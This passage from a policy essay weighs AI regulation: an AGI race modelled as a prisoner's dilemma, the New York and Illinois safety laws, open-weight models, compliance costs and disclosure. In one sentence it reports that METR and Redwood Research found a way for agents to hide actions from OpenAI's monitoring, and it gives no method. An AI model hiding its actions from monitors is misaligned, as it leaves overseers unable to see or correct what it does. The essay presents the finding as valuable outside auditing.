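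Governments may also avoid strict rules for fear of helping a rival country. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less effort to reduce risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. If being first seems worth more than the added risk, both are likely to speed up. If the risk seems greater, they may still speed up, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable. A government that believes being first is worth more than the added risk has little reason to make its own companies slow down.

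Like Trump's objection to Amodei's plan, this is a strong argument against a rule that would delay developers by a year or two, but a weak one against the state laws, which mostly require reports and an annual audit. Rules can also apply to foreign companies that want to sell where the rules are in force. The RAISE Act covers models that operate in New York, wherever the developer is based. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, which few companies would want to give up. But regulators can't use access to customers to influence a foreign military project or a company that sells only in its own country.

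Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Once a developer has published a model, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Many of these models also fall below the computing threshold in the state laws. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, one twenty-fifth of that threshold. A fine based on turnover hardly deters a developer that gives its model away, although the EU's maximum fine is never less than €15 million, which could matter to a small developer.

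Regulators could still impose duties on companies that run open-weight models for customers, though not on people who run them privately. Rules for the leading developers also provide some time to prepare, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That may be long enough to repair the security flaws a new model can find, but it isn't long enough if the model can help make a biological weapon, since the same ability will soon be available without safeguards.

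### Who bears the cost, and what it buys

Rules can protect established companies by raising costs that larger companies absorb more easily. A $2 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in sales 0.4% of its revenue, but one with $65 billion in sales 0.003%. The revenue threshold partly answers this objection by sparing start-ups, but a company that grows past it takes on several duties at once. In Illinois, large developers must also share the cost of administering the law.

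The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and companies allowed to discuss tests could use the same meetings to agree on prices or keep out competitors. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, and notes that American competition authorities already weigh the benefits and harms of some joint standards. He doesn't claim that exempting developers from competition law would be harmless. It would be safer for a government to set the standard after hearing from smaller companies and outside researchers.

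Less competition can make AI safer. Jensen and colleagues' largest subsidy, for example, improves safety by leaving one developer with no serious rivals. People who want strict rules may therefore accept some protection for incumbents. That protection also gives a few companies more power, which the models don't include as a harm.

A rule can also cost money without making anything safer. A company might employ 20 people to write reports that nobody uses, while its engineers train and release models as before. If every covered developer did this, they would all pay a tax, but the chance of disaster would stay the same. This is a real possibility under the state laws, because they let developers choose their own frameworks.

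Disclosure can still improve safety indirectly. Insurers could use incident reports to set prices, and customers could compare frameworks. The Illinois law protects employees who report violations, and the engrossed bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Outside reviewers can also find faults that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, for example, discovered a way for agents to hide actions from OpenAI's monitoring. But they found it by examining how the system worked, and an auditor who only compares records with a framework might never do that.

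The engrossed bill requires Illinois to publish its first summary of critical incidents by January 2029. The count alone will be hard to interpret, because better reporting could raise it even as models become safer. Regulators would learn more by hiding the same known faults in several developers' test systems and recording how many each auditor finds. If auditors missed most of them, the state could require hands-on testing instead of more paperwork.
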